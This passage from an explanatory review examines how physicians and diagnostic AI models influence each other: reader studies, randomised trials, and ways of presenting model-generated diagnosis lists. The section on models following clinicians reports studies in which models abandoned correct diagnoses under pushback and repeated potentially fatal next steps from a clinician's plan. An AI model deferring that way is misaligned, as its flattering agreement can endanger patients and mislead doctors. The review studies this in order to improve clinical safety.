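These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. Explanations have not been a reliable safeguard in other studies either. Jabbour and colleagues' visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice, and Yu and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning gave no protection. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians'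 agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

### Physicians also ignore good suggestions

Google's 2023 reader study is now mainly of historical interest because its model is several generations old, but it tested full lists of diagnoses instead of single answers. McDuff and colleagues had 20 internists list possible diagnoses for difficult hospital cases, then revise each list using either a search engine or the model. One physician in each group worked on each of the 302 cases.

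| | Correct diagnosis in first ten | Correct diagnosis first | Average entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians before assistance | 34% | 16% | 6.4 |
| Physicians after search | 44% | 24% | 6.9 |
| Physicians after using the model | 52% | 25% | 7.6 |
| Model alone | 59% | 29% | Not given |

Physicians' lists included the correct diagnosis more often when they used the model than when they used search, but ranked it first at almost the same rate. Even with this help, their lists included it less often than the model's own lists did, so the physicians must have left out some of the model's correct suggestions.

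McDuff and colleagues did not report how physicians did when the model was wrong, but they did report that 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis after physicians used the model. The overall percentages imply a net gain of only about 62, so about 11 lists must have lost it. For search, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis and, by the same calculation, about 12 lost it. Physicians therefore dropped correct diagnoses about as often after using the model as after an ordinary search.

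Later trials also found that clinicians underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group.

Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that physicians don't simply copy a model. In a trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's reports from those of physicians who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses and test orders did not differ significantly either. A few physicians could still have followed a wrong suggestion without changing the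 overall pattern.

### Can a near miss help?

A wrong diagnosis may still lead to the right next step. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that naming the right family of rare diseases could lead to a specialist referral, a genetic test or further scans, and that their own strict scoring gave no credit for naming the family. In the knee-replacement case, clinicians who suspected a heart attack could move the woman to a monitored bed, where a cardiologist might think of a clot.

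Neither rare-disease study fairly tested whether a near miss helps physicians. Yu and colleagues' very wide confidence interval suggests that few or no physicians reached the correct diagnosis after seeing a list without it, so near misses rarely led them to the answer immediately. But the physicians couldn't order a test or consult a colleague, which is how a near miss would usually help.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give physicians three kinds of list for the same patient: one with the correct diagnosis, one with only near misses, and one with only unrelated conditions. They would also have to track tests, referrals and delays as well as the final diagnosis. None of these trials did so, and the claim that near misses make a list safe still rests on graders' judgement.

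### Models follow clinicians too

A doctor who doubts a list might ask another model for a second opinion, and would probably mention the diagnoses already being considered. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how such information affects a model's answer. They gave 61 difficult hospital cases to 21 versions and settings of eight models, with or without a clinician's list. They instructed the models to do their own analysis even when a list was present.

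When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often on average, though some of that gain came from copying. They included it 5.4 points less often when the list lacked it. That effect varied by model, from a fall of 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. By contrast, a mistaken diagnosis of a harmless condition had no consistent effect on escalation in Cortico's test.

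The poor clinician's plans also included harmful next steps, which expert raters had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, and 30% of them in more than half of the runs.

Arguing with a model doesn't necessarily reveal which of its answers are reliable. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases. A model can therefore change or keep its answer because of a general tendency to agree or resist.

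If one model leaves out pulmonary embolism and the doctor adopts its list, a second model that sees the list could leave out the embolism too. The doctor would then have two opinions that seem independent but share the same mistake.

### Changing how doctors see the list

One possible safeguard is to ask doctors for their own list before showing them the model's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this with showing the analysis first, in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first did significantly better, by about 9 points.

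So the trial gives no evidence that answering first improves average performance. But the model alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. Answering first should matter most when the model is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not report those cases separately. Answering first can't be a complete safeguard, since Chanda and colleagues' participants also did so and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed.

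Among the physicians who answered before using the model, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they used it. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their differential. If confidence rises almost everywhere, physicians can't use it to identify the cases in which their answers got worse.

Physicians who answered first could also influence the model. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues therefore recommend getting the model's list before telling it the clinician's ideas, at least for models that conform easily. Software could protect both opinions by hiding the clinician's list from the model, and the model's list from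 the clinician, until both are complete.

Lopez and colleagues also tested adding a statement to the prompt that the clinician is not confident in their own reasoning. Without that statement, GPT-5 with no reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when given no clinician's list and 65.1% when given a poor one. Adding the statement eliminated this drop and preserved the benefit of a good list, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

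Showing the model's confidence is less clearly helpful. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve performance on average, mainly because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Help worked best when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, therefore proposed showing AI advice only when clinicians are unsure. That would work only if the AI's confidence were reliable, and it would not protect an unsure doctor from a confident AI mistake.

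Hiding the ranks might reduce anchoring on the first entry, but none of these trials compared ranked and unranked lists. It would also remove useful information, since the first entry is often the best. Chanda and colleagues suggest other changes researchers could test, such as a warning when the system found only weak evidence, or a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic.

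A list could also include an entry for a cause not yet identified. Doctors already write such entries. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the admitting doctor recorded "left scapular lesion under investigation", although the notes show the doctor was considering the rare disease the patient turned out to have.
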